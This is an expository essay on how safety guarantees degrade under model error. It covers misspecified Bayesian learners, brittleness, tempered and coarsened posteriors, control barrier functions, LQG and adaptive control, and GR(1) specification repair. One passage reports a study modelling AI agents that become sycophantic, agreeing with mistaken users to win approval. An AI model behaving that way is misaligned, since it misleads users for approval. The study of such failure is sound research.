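Sometimes the closest hypothesis is good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve can wrongly assume normally distributed noise and still find the right curve.

But a hypothesis can be close to the truth in KL divergence and still be far from it in the ways that matter for safety. Suppose an accident has a true probability of one in a million per step, and a hypothesis assigns it one in a billion. This thousandfold error adds about 0.000006 nats per step to the hypothesis's KL divergence from the truth. A second hypothesis has the accident rate right but assigns a 50.2% chance of heads to a fair coin flipped once per step, which adds about 0.000008 nats. If the two hypotheses are otherwise equal, the posterior concentrates on the one that underestimates the accident rate.

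Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe a similar problem with extreme values. A learner whose hypotheses are all normal distributions ends up with the right mean and standard deviation, but not necessarily the right tails. It will estimate that an observation at least six standard deviations from the mean has a chance of about two in a billion. For some distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance is 1 in 36, or 14 million times higher. They concede that anyone would soon notice that data from such an extreme distribution were not normal. A distribution with a normal-looking middle and somewhat fatter tails could go unnoticed for much longer.

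Misspecification also affects the learner's stated uncertainty. A 95% *credible interval* is a range to which the posterior gives 95% probability. In well-behaved realizable models with plenty of data, such intervals contain the truth in about 95% of repeated experiments. Suppose a learner with a flat prior assumes that a sensor's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, but the readings are also 0.1 too high on average. After 100 readings, the interval contains the true value in about 83% of experiments. After 10,000 readings, the interval extends only 0.02 either side of its centre and almost never contains the true value. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) points out that the posterior narrows at its usual rate whether or not the distribution it is approaching resembles the data.

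### Two coins, both wrong

The theorem does not determine what happens when two hypotheses are equally close. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, and gives each a prior probability of 1/2.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a random walk that goes up or down by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ with equal probability. After 10,000 flips its standard deviation is $100 \ln 4 \approx 139$ nats. The median distance from zero is about 94 nats, and the distance exceeds 100 nats in 47% of runs.

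A result of 5,034 heads and 4,966 tails is ordinary for a fair coin. It gives odds of $4^{68}$, or about $10^{41}$ to one, in favour of the 80% hypothesis, although the 20% hypothesis is equally far from the truth. In about 98% of runs of 10,000 flips, the learner assigns more than 99% probability to one of the two. The log odds follow a random walk that returns to zero with probability one, so the learner will eventually switch to the other hypothesis and later switch back, but the expected wait for a return is infinite.

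The learner's initial prediction was perfect, since an even mixture of 20% and 80% is 50%, but updating on the data made its predictions worse.

A near-tie behaves the same way for a long time. If the coin's true chance of heads is 60.5%, two of the learner's 101 hypotheses, 60% and 61%, fit almost equally well. The 60% hypothesis fits better by an average of only 0.0000003 nats per flip, and it takes around four billion flips for this advantage to outweigh random variation. Until then, the posterior can put nearly all its weight on either value, which does little harm because both are off by only half a percentage point.

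*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) discusses a milder version in which one model contains every bias towards heads and the other every bias towards tails. If the coin is fair, then with enough data the posterior probability of the heads model behaves like a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 instead of settling at 1/2, so there is always about a 10% chance that it exceeds 0.9. The estimate of the bias itself does converge to 50%, so the predictions are accurate and only the posterior probabilities of the models are arbitrary. The paradox's name comes from biology, where Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees often give implausibly high probabilities.

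### Coins that are not random

Gelb uses two predictable sequences to distinguish mild misspecification from severe. Her learner assumes that flips are independent and initially treats every bias as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it therefore assigns a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ to the next flip being heads, which is Laplace's rule.

For example, if a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimated probability of heads settles at 1/2. This is harmless if only the long-run frequency of heads matters.

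The other sequence starts with one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After ten runs there have been 341 heads and 682 tails, and the learner gives tails a probability of 67%. The next 1,024 flips are all heads. The learner still favours tails for the first third of that run. By the end it gives heads 67%, and the next 2,048 flips are all tails. Its probability for heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 for ever. The theorem on closest hypotheses does not apply, because the flips are not independent draws from one distribution and the frequency of heads has no limit.

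The relative guarantee holds even here. At the ends of the runs, the learner's average log-loss tends to 0.64 nats per flip. This matches the best fixed bias in hindsight and is slightly better than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. But a system that acted on whichever outcome the learner gave the higher probability would be wrong for hundreds of flips in a row, and later for millions.

### Worse predictions with more data

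*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) presents a simple case in which a learner is apparently unsafe even though its data are independent and there is a unique closest hypothesis.

In the experiment, a fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, $x$ was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and $y$ was zero plus normal noise. On tails, both $x$ and $y$ were exactly zero. The learner's hypotheses were polynomials of degree up to 50, with noise of the same size everywhere. The correct curve, $y = 0$, was in the class and had substantial prior probability. Only the noise assumption was wrong, since about half the points had no noise.

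As the data accumulated, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predicted $y$ badly, even though these easy points lie exactly on the right curve and should have helped. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same learner only on the noisy points, for which its noise model was correct, it did very well.

They trace the failure to *hypercompression*, in which an average of hypotheses fits the data much better than any single hypothesis does. For example, many wiggly curves might all pass close to zero at $x=0$ and spread out elsewhere. Their average predicts little variation at $x=0$ and a lot away from it, which matches the data in a way that no single hypothesis in the class can. Because the average has low log-loss, the posterior settles on these curves even though each one is a poor fit. The learner therefore achieves low log-loss, which its guarantee covers,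 but predicts $y$ badly.

Grünwald and van Ommen's evidence is experimental and comes from finite classes and finite samples. They say they have not proved inconsistency, although Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved it for a related but more artificial classification problem. When the learner used a single high-dimensional model instead of choosing among degrees, it did recover, but only after far more data than a correct model would need. A smaller effect persisted when the easy points were slightly noisy and lay elsewhere.

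### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues studied how much a slight change to the model can alter the conclusions. Their theorem concerns continuous data recorded to high precision. It applies to any model, any quantity of interest and any permitted change, however small in total variation. If the data are precise enough, some altered models within that distance give posterior estimates at opposite ends of the range that the original prior allowed. This holds for any number of observations.

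Suppose a learner wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, and its model has a parameter $\theta$ that moves the distribution from one end of the range to the other. The learner observes a single value very close to 1/2, so its estimate of the mean is 1/2. Cutting the probability of a tiny interval around the observed value by a factor of a billion for every $\theta$ below 0.999 hardly changes any of the model's distributions, because the interval is so narrow. But the observation is now overwhelming evidence against every $\theta$ below 0.999, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

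One obvious objection is that whoever makes the cut must already know the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a worst-case analysis of priors always works this way, so accepting the objection would mean dismissing the whole field of robust Bayesian analysis. They accept that such worst cases are not the only measure of robustness.

Another objection is that the altered models look absurd because they make the observed data improbable. In response, the three researchers required every distribution in a class to give each data point a probability within a factor $\gamma$ of a fixed reference. In their example, the largest possible estimate rises from 1/2 before any data to $1/(1+\gamma^{-2n})$ after $n$ very precise observations. With $\gamma = 1.1$, this is 87% after 10 observations and 99.99% after 50. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the problem, but then every distribution gives the data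 the same probability, so the learner cannot learn anything.

The theorem shows that bad models exist close to every good one, but not that a modeller who writes down a prior before seeing the data is likely to choose one of the bad ones. It therefore seems less worrying than the regression example, where nobody tailored the model to the data. Owhadi and colleagues note, however, that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with coins. In *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), Owhadi and Scovel write that brittleness does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods and holds more generally.

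Owhadi and colleagues give another example, in which the prior is changed without knowledge of the data. One prior excludes the true distribution. A second is identical except that a small share of its probability, $\varepsilon$, has been moved to the true distribution. The two priors differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, but with enough data the learner using the second converges to the truth, while the learner using the first never gets near it. This holds for any positive $\varepsilon$, however small, and a finite comparison of the learners' early predictions may not show which prior includes the truth.

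### Tempering and coarsening

Most repairs make the learner update more slowly. A *tempered* posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$\text{posterior}(h) \propto w_h\,P_h(x_{1:n})^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the learner ignores the data. *SafeBayes* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) chooses $\eta$ from the data. It tries a list of rates such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For each rate, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points, and records the average log-loss that a hypothesis drawn from this posterior would have on the next point. It then picks the rate with the lowest total loss.

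SafeBayes scores each hypothesis separately and then averages the scores. An ordinary Bayesian would instead score the averaged prediction, which rewards hypercompression and selects a learning rate close to 1. On 100 points from the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the experiments, it did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right.

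SafeBayes would not help the learner with two wrong coins. Both hypotheses have the same expected log-loss on every flip, so no learning rate has an advantage over another. At any fixed rate above zero, the random walk still grows without limit, and lowering the rate only makes its steps smaller.

Miller and Dunson's *coarsened* posterior does help there. They condition on the event that the data are *close* to what a hypothesis would produce, instead of on the exact data. When closeness means KL divergence, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

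$$\eta = \frac{1}{1+n/\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ tolerates a larger model error. However much data arrives, the learner behaves as if it had seen at most $\alpha$ observations. With $\alpha = 100$, the result of 5,034 heads in 10,000 flips gives the 80% hypothesis a probability of 72% instead of near-certainty, and with more flips the probability tends to 1/2.

Their example tests whether a coin is fair when faulty recording makes it appear to land heads 51% of the time. They allow for a shift of about two percentage points, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1{,}250$. If 51% of 100,000 recorded flips are heads, their formula gives a 96% probability that the coin is fair, compared with about one in two million under Bayes' rule. If 56% are heads, well outside the tolerance, their formula gives a probability of 0.4%.

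However, a coarsened posterior never becomes certain, even when the model is exactly right, and choosing $\alpha$ requires a rough idea of the model error in advance. Neither method adds the true hypothesis to the class. At best they lead to the closest hypothesis or to a realistic spread around it, and that hypothesis can still underestimate the probability of a rare accident by a factor of a thousand. Neither method helps a bound on harm that relies on the true hypothesis keeping some posterior probability. Detecting that the whole class is wrong requires a separate predictive check, which compares the data with what the fitted model would generate.

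### When actions shape the data

In the examples so far, the data would have been the same whatever the learner believed. An agent's beliefs influence its actions, and its actions influence what it sees, so the closest hypothesis can depend on the agent's own behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo define a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* as a combination of behaviour and belief in which

- the behaviour is optimal given the belief, and
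- the belief puts all its probability on the hypotheses closest in KL divergence to the truth, judged on the data that this behaviour produces.

They prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. It need not settle down at all.

One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are actually independent, and feedback has no effect. The instructor assumes that the second performance will equal the first plus some effect of the feedback, and so overlooks that unusually good or bad performances tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Criticised students have usually done badly and do better next time, while praised students usually do worse, so the instructor concludes that criticism improves performance and praise worsens it.

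This belief leads an instructor who cares about results to criticise some good performances, despite a reputational penalty for criticising good work or praising bad work. If the penalty is twice the performance's distance from the average, in equilibrium the instructor praises only the best 19% of performances instead of the best half. The instructor then believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.43, and observing more students only makes the instructor more confident of this.

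A wrong model can still lead to good decisions. In another of their examples, a worker faces tax rates that rise with income but believes that the rate on each extra dollar is constant. If the worker estimates this rate from how tax changes with income, the estimate is right on average near the chosen income, and the worker puts in the optimal effort. A worker who instead mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on the next dollar works too much.

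*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. In its model of sycophancy, an agent can agree with a mistaken user or give an honest correction. Users approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of honesty with probability $p_H$. The agent acts to win approval, but its hypotheses have a single parameter $\theta$, with agreement winning approval with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot represent a world in which users usually approve of both.

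Suppose $p_H = 0.8$ and $p_S = 0.6$, so honesty is the better choice. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and continues to agree. An agent that is always honest sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and stays honest. Both behaviors are equilibria, and an agent moves towards agreement if it has agreed more than 75% of the time so far. If both probabilities are below one half, each action makes the other look better and the agent alternates between them. Honesty is the only lasting outcome when $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$, whereas an agent with a correct model would need only $p_H > p_S$.

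Safety fails abruptly in this model. With $p_H$ at 0.8, raising $p_S$ from 0.49 to 0.51 creates a second, sycophantic equilibrium, although honesty is still rewarded much more. Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should work on what an agent can believe as well as on its rewards, and they report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the predicted regions. However, this match does not establish that the models hold the one-parameter belief on which the sycophantic equilibrium depends. An agent that estimated the two approval rates separately, and sometimes tried both actions, would learn that honesty is approved more often.

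## Controllers proved safe for a model of their environment

For cruise controls, autopilots and most other machines with a safety proof, engineers choose a model in advance and keep it. Unlike the agents in the previous section, these machines do not learn from data. Feedback can limit the harm from an error in the model, but only if the machine has enough force in reserve to correct its course.

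### Keeping a system inside a set

To prove a controller safe, engineers usually look for an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. If none of these states is an accident and the system starts in one of them, no accident can happen. For the car with the 8 m/s² brakes, one such set is every combination of speed $v$ and distance $d$ to the wall with $v^2 \le 16d$. The car can stop in time from any of these states, and it stays in the set while it brakes.

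A *control barrier function* describes such a set with a single number. It is a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Write $\dot h(x,u)$ for the rate at which $h$ changes when the controller takes action $u$. The controller must always choose an action with

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, often simply $\lambda h$ for some constant $\lambda$. Deep inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. With $\alpha(h) = \lambda h$, a system that starts at $h_0 > 0$ has $h \ge h_0e^{-\lambda t}$ at time $t$, which never reaches zero.

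A *safety filter* can enforce this inequality on the actions of any other controller. If a proposed action satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that does. For many machines, finding that action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step.

The filter uses the assumed dynamics to calculate $\dot h$. If the machine moves differently, the filter may approve an action that lowers $h$ faster than the inequality allows. The inequality provides some protection against this. Outside the set, $h$ is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the filter has to choose an action that raises $h$. If an unexpected push moves the system out of the set, the filter therefore steers it back.

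### A push that the model leaves out

An object on a line must stay at $x \ge 0$. The controller sets the object's velocity directly, so the model is $\dot x = u$. With $h = x$ and $\lambda = 2$, the filter enforces $u \ge -2x$, which keeps $x$ from becoming negative in the model.

If the model leaves out a push of 0.1 towards the boundary, the true velocity is $u - 0.1$, which is at least $-2x - 0.1$. This lower bound is positive whenever $x$ is below −0.05, so $x$ can fall to −0.05 but no further. In general, a push of size $\delta$ allows $x$ to fall to $-\delta/2$.

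Kolathaya and Ames developed this idea for general systems in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018). A system is *input-to-state safe* if there is an increasing function $\gamma$, with $\gamma(0)=0$, such that under any disturbance of size at most $\delta$ the enlarged set

$$\{x : h(x) \ge -\gamma(\delta)\}$$

is invariant. If a disturbance of size $\delta$ can change $\dot h$ by at most $G\delta$, the argument for the object on a line gives $\gamma(\delta) = G\delta/\lambda$. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) requires explicitly that the enlarged set grow with $\delta$ and coincide with the original set at $\delta = 0$. The guarantee therefore degrades gracefully if the loss is how far $h$ falls below zero. Engineers have applied the method to automated vehicles (*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State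 Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, 2022) and to humanoid robots (*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, 2026).

Whether the enlarged set is acceptable depends on what lies just beyond the original boundary. Sinking to −0.05 does no harm if $x = 0$ is a line painted some way in front of a wall, but if $x = 0$ is the wall itself, the object crashes. Engineers who know that the push never exceeds 0.1 can move the boundary and enforce $u \ge -2(x - 0.05)$, which keeps $x$ at or above zero. They can also raise $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, the object sinks only to −0.01, but the filter intervenes later and more sharply, so it relies more on fast sensors and motors.

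Other errors can have the same effect as a push. If a sensor reads 0.05 too high, the filter enforces $u \ge -2(x+0.05)$, and the object can again sink to −0.05.

A delay is more dangerous. Suppose the other controller always heads for the boundary, so that the filter sets the velocity, and each command takes effect $\tau$ seconds late. The object then follows $\dot x(t) = -2x(t-\tau)$. For delays up to about 0.18 seconds, it can still approach zero without overshooting. With longer delays it oscillates around zero, and above about 0.79 seconds the oscillations grow without limit. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 protects against a push but makes the system more vulnerable to delay, dividing both thresholds by five.

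### When the controller runs out of force

The filter on the line could command any velocity, whereas real motors and brakes have limits. Take a system with

$$\dot x = x + u, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

Here $x$ might be the tilt of a balancing robot, which falls faster the further it leans, and $u$ the effort of its motor. The robot starts at $x = -0.95$. With the motor at full power, it moves back towards upright at a speed of $-0.95 + 1 = 0.05$. An adverse push of 0.04 reduces this to 0.01, and the robot still recovers. A push of 0.1 makes the speed −0.05, and the robot falls, however good its controller is. If the push is $d$ and the motor stays at full power,

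$$x(t) = -1 + d + (0.05 - d)\,e^t.$$

| Push | Initial speed at full power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | upright after 3.0 s |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | upright after 4.6 s |
| 0.049 | 0.001 | upright after 6.9 s |
| 0.051 | −0.001 | falls, passing −2 after 7.0 s |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | falls, passing −2 after 3.1 s |

The margin is 0.05, and just beyond it the robot cannot recover. The two pushes closest to the threshold have nearly the same effect for the first few seconds. After three seconds, the robot is at −0.931 in one case and −0.969 in the other.

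Input-to-state safety does not help here, because it requires the controller to be able to satisfy the barrier inequality outside the original set as well as inside, and once the tilt passes −1, no permitted effort can reverse the fall even without a push. Keeping the robot away from the edge does help. A filter that never lets it lean further than 0.5 leaves enough power to resist a push of 0.5, but it also prevents larger tilts even when they would be safe.

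### Designs for a gradual loss of safety

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, compared ways of building a margin into the barrier inequality. Let $y$ measure how strongly the control input acts on $h$ in the current state. A disturbance of size $d$ that enters through the same channel, such as an error in a motor's force, can lower $\dot h$ by at most $yd$. The engineer therefore makes the filter enforce a stricter inequality,

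$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h) + \rho(y),$$

so that under the disturbance at least $\rho(y) - yd$ of the margin remains. The choice of $\rho$ determines how safety is lost:

- With $\rho(y) = \gamma_1y$, the remainder is $y(\gamma_1 - d)$. The original set stays safe for any disturbance up to $\gamma_1$. Beyond that the shortfall can be as large as $y(d-\gamma_1)$, and since $y$ may have no upper limit, the theorem promises nothing.
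- With $\rho(y) = \gamma_2y^2$, the remainder is never below $-d^2/4\gamma_2$, whatever $y$ is. This is the usual input-to-state safe design. It guarantees some enlarged set for every disturbance, but in general it does not guarantee the original set for even a small one.
- With $\rho(y) = \gamma_1y + \gamma_2y^2$, the original set stays safe up to $\gamma_1$, and beyond that the shortfall is at most $(d-\gamma_1)^2/4\gamma_2$.

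For $\alpha(h) = 2h$, $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ and $\gamma_2 = 1$, the lowest value that $h$ can reach is:

| Disturbance | Linear margin | Quadratic margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | no guarantee | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| 2 | no guarantee | −0.50 | −0.28 |

A machine with the linear margin might not fail at 0.51. If $y$ has an upper limit, as it does for the object on a line, the loss beyond the threshold is also limited, but an engineer would have to prove this separately.

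Engineers can build the combined controller without knowing how large the disturbance will be, and need that number only to work out what the controller guarantees. If there are no limits on the control input, the design also works for any system that has an ordinary barrier function. If the input is limited, Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest raising $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ until the margin is sufficient or the controller reaches those limits.

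The main case is a controller that has only an estimate of the state. If its output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the state, an estimate that is off by $\delta$ has the same effect as a disturbance of at most $L\delta$. In general, this gives two thresholds for $\delta$. Below the first, the original set is safe, between the two an enlarged set is safe, and above the second there is no guarantee. Very large values of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ also make the controller react more sharply to small changes in the estimate, which raises $L$ and lowers both thresholds. Too much margin can therefore make the system less robust.

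They tested this in a simulation in which a robot had to stay in a corridor while its other controller followed a path that ran outside it. The position estimate always placed the robot further inside the corridor than it was. An ordinary barrier filter let the robot out even when the error was only 0.1. The quadratic margin also let it out at that error, though not as far, and the combined margin kept it inside up to a threshold error. With $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 2$ and an error of 0.1, however, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not follow the path at all.

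Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, applied the combined margin to delays. Their safety filter predicts the system's state when a command takes effect and applies the barrier inequality to that state. They treat prediction errors as a disturbance. In their simulation, a car at 20 m/s follows another at 14 m/s, 105 m ahead, and each command takes 1.2 seconds to act. A filter that ignored the delay broke both the distance and acceleration limits. The predicting filter met both limits when it used the correct delay. When it instead assumed a delay of 0.6 seconds, it broke the distance limit, and adding the margin corrected this.

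Kiss and colleagues also show that a controller may be able to satisfy each of two limits on its own but not both. For example, a car may need to brake harder than its brakes allow. Adding a margin can create such a conflict because it requires harder braking from the same brakes.

A different approach is to plan for the first boundary to fail. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, define a primary boundary at $h = 0$, such as a safe following distance, and a failsafe boundary at $h = -1$, such as a collision. Their filter enforces

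$$\dot h \ge -\gamma\,\frac{h}{h+1}.$$

Near $h = 0$ this behaves like an ordinary barrier, but the required correction grows without limit as $h$ approaches −1. They prove that a system that starts between the boundaries at $h = 0$ and $h = -1$ never reaches the second and returns to the first. If a steady push lowers $h$ at a rate $d$, a short calculation shows that the push and the correction balance at $h = -d/(\gamma + d)$, which is above −1 however large the push is.

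This works only if the actuators are strong enough. Moon and colleagues simulate an object moving at 25 m/s towards a wall, starting 4 m or 1 m away from it. An ordinary barrier filter lets it crash from both distances, while theirs always stops it, with peak accelerations of 200 to 5,500 m/s². Even constant braking would need 78 m/s² from 4 m and 313 m/s² from 1 m, so no filter could prevent either crash for a car that can brake at only 8 m/s². They leave out actuator limits to show that the ordinary barrier can fail even when the actuators are unlimited. With realistic limits, their failsafe guarantee would also fail abruptly once stopping required more braking than the actuators could deliver.

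### Two warnings from the history of control

Control engineers learned long before barrier functions that a sound proof can leave almost no room for error in the model. In the 1970s, a standard way to design controllers was the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method. It combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements, with a regulator that responds optimally to that estimate. A regulator that measures the whole state directly has generous stability margins. With a single actuator, for instance, the system stays stable if the actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or any number of times stronger.

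John Doyle asked in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) what margins remain when the regulator has to rely on the estimate. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His example has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. Let $f$ be the regulator's gain, $g$ the Kalman filter's gain and $m$ the actual strength of the actuator as a multiple of its modelled strength. Stability requires both

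$$1 + (1-m)fg > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f + g - 4 + 2(m-1)fg > 0.$$

If the designer's choices make both gains 10, the system is unstable when the actuator is more than 1% stronger or more than 8% weaker than the model assumes. If both gains are 100, an actuator that is 0.01% too strong puts the system at the limit of stability. Every individual LQG design tolerates some error, but that tolerance can be arbitrarily small, and the optimality proof gives no indication of its size.

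The second warning concerned *adaptive* controllers, which adjust their own gains during operation. By 1980, researchers had proved several of them stable for machines with unknown parameters, but the proofs assumed that the form of the machine's equations was known. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein examined what happens when that assumption is false.

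In their best-known example, the model describes a machine that responds within about a second. The real machine also has a lag of around a fifteenth of a second, which the model omits. The model remains stable however strongly the controller corrects errors, but in the real machine a feedback gain above about 17 causes growing oscillations. The adaptive controller changes its gain in response to tracking errors, and a small persistent disturbance in the measurements ensures that there is always some error. The gain can therefore drift upwards for a long time while the machine appears to work well, until it passes about 17 and the machine becomes unstable. Reducing the disturbance mostly delays the instability rather than preventing it, so safety does not degrade gradually as the disturbance grows.

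*Robust control* theory includes the model error in the theorem. Its basic tool is the *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames published in 1966. The theorem divides the system into two blocks that feed each other, one containing the known part and the other everything the model leaves out. If the first multiplies the size of any signal by at most $a$, the second by at most $b$, and $ab < 1$, then a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop and the system is stable. For example, if the omitted part returns at most 20% of any signal, stability is guaranteed as long as the known part amplifies signals less than fivefold. Engineers can design a controller to keep that amplification low, and they know in advance how much model error it will tolerate.

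The *gap metric*, which Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary introduced in 1980, measures the distance between two models by how differently they behave under feedback. For example, without feedback, the machine $2\dot x = -x + 100u$ settles down, while $2\dot x = x + 100u$ runs away. With the feedback $u = -x$, both settle, at rates of 50.5 and 49.5 per second. In a later version of the metric, which runs from 0 to 1, their distance is only 0.02. A controller with a margin of 0.3 stabilises every machine within 0.3 of its model. The theory supplied the explicit radius that LQG lacked, but someone still has to establish that the real machine lies within it. The theory also guarantees only stability, which doesn't by itself keep a machine from hitting a wall.

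Recent work combines adaptive control with barrier functions. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025), the controller makes the real machine follow a simulated *reference model*. A barrier filter keeps the reference model away from the safety boundary by a buffer proportional to the gap between the machine and the model. As the controller adapts, the gap closes and the buffer shrinks to a small preset size, so the machine regains nearly all of its operating range. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) extends the idea to machines whose actuator strength is also unknown.

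Both guarantees cover unknown parameters in equations of a known form. Fisher and colleagues also require the uncertainty to act through the same channels as the controls, and Autenrieb and colleagues require known upper bounds on the parameter errors. Neither theorem would cover the omitted lag in the 1985 example, because it is an error in the form of the equations. Controllers that learn the form of the dynamics from data need other methods.

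### When a logical assumption fails

So far, the errors have had a size. Some controllers instead rest on logical assumptions, which are either true or false. In *reactive synthesis*, engineers write down what they assume about the environment and what the controller must guarantee, and software constructs a controller that satisfies

$$\text{assumptions} \Rightarrow \text{guarantees}.$$

A popular format for such specifications is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, which restricts the formulas enough to make synthesis practical.

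An implication is true whenever its first part is false, which logicians call *vacuous satisfaction*. A controller therefore meets its specification in any environment that breaks an assumption, whatever the controller does. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses a version of GR(1) in which the controller must follow its step-by-step rules until the environment first violates an assumption. After that it has no obligations, even if the environment returns to normal a moment later.

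One example is a pump in a coal mine. The controller must switch the pump on when the water is high and off when there is methane, because the pump could ignite the gas and cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, even once, a controller can run the pump in methane from then on and still satisfy its specification. The controller may still behave sensibly, but the synthesis does not guarantee that it will keep the pump off when there is methane.

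Georgescu and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to make such controllers robust. In *k-robustness*, engineers assign costs to violations by the environment and the controller, and the controller's total cost must be at most $k$ times the environment's. If $k = 2$ and the environment commits three violations that cost 1 each, the controller's violations may cost at most 6. This logical guarantee degrades gracefully, though it depends on someone choosing sensible costs. *(k, b)-resilience* instead requires the controller to withstand glitches of up to $k$ steps, as long as at least $b$ normal steps separate them and the glitches eventually stop.

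One method rewrites the specification after a violation. It starts from a record of what the environment did and looks for weaker assumptions that allow this behaviour. It then weakens the guarantees only as far as necessary for a controller to exist. Dropping every assumption and guarantee would always meet both requirements, but the resulting specification would be useless because it would guarantee nothing.

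A simple baseline deletes whole formulas. It removes each assumption that the record violates and checks whether a controller still exists. If none does, it finds the smallest groups of guarantees that conflict and removes just enough guarantees to break up every group. For the mine, it can drop either the methane rule, which leads to a pump that is always on, or the water rule, which leads to a pump that is always off.

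The finer method changes formulas instead of deleting them. It can

- add a condition, so that "pump on when the water is high" becomes "pump on when the water is high and there is no methane";
- add an alternative to what must happen;
- replace "now" with "eventually".

The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The software generates weaker versions of the violated assumptions that fit the record.
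2. It tests whether a controller exists for each version with all the original guarantees. If any version passes, it combines the best ones and stops.
3. If none passes, it takes the strongest version and computes how the environment could force the controller to break a guarantee.
4. It weakens the guarantees just enough to permit the behaviour found in step 3, and tests again.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 along every promising branch until the remaining specifications all have controllers, and then discards those that are weaker than necessary.

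In another example, a device called an arbiter grants two components access to a shared connection, and its specification assumes that nobody ever locks the arbiter. After somebody did, an earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the guarantee that a locked arbiter grants no access. The new search space includes a weaker assumption, that the arbiter always eventually becomes active again, and this is enough to keep all four guarantees.

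When several repairs have the same guarantees, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one with the strongest assumptions. This is unusual, since a controller that needs weaker assumptions works in more environments. They argue that a single violation reveals little about what else the environment might do. If the software weakens the assumptions a lot in the wrong direction, a different violation may force it to weaken them again, and they may then be too weak to support all the guarantees. The drawback is that a specification weakened just enough to allow one violation is more likely to fail at the next.

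When two repairs keep different guarantees, a person has to choose between them, because nobody can show by logic alone, for example, that an explosion is worse than a flood.

In all five of their case studies, the finer method found a repair that they rank above the baseline's, and it kept all the original guarantees. In the mine, however, no pump setting can satisfy both rules while high water and methane are present together. A repaired specification that keeps both rules must still assume, in some narrower form, that the two will not coincide while the new controller is running. If they do, the specification again allows the controller to do anything.

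The search is also slow. For the mine, it went through 809 specifications that had no controller and 3,762 that had one before it found one answer. Georgescu and colleagues say it is too slow to use during operation for now, so engineers would have to predict violations and prepare repairs in advance. A monitor such as Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex, which switches to a fallback controller, can react at once.

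### Verified programs and the software around them

In ordinary software, too, an assumption about the surrounding code or network either holds or fails. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code of three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and traced 11 of them to the unverified code around the proofs.

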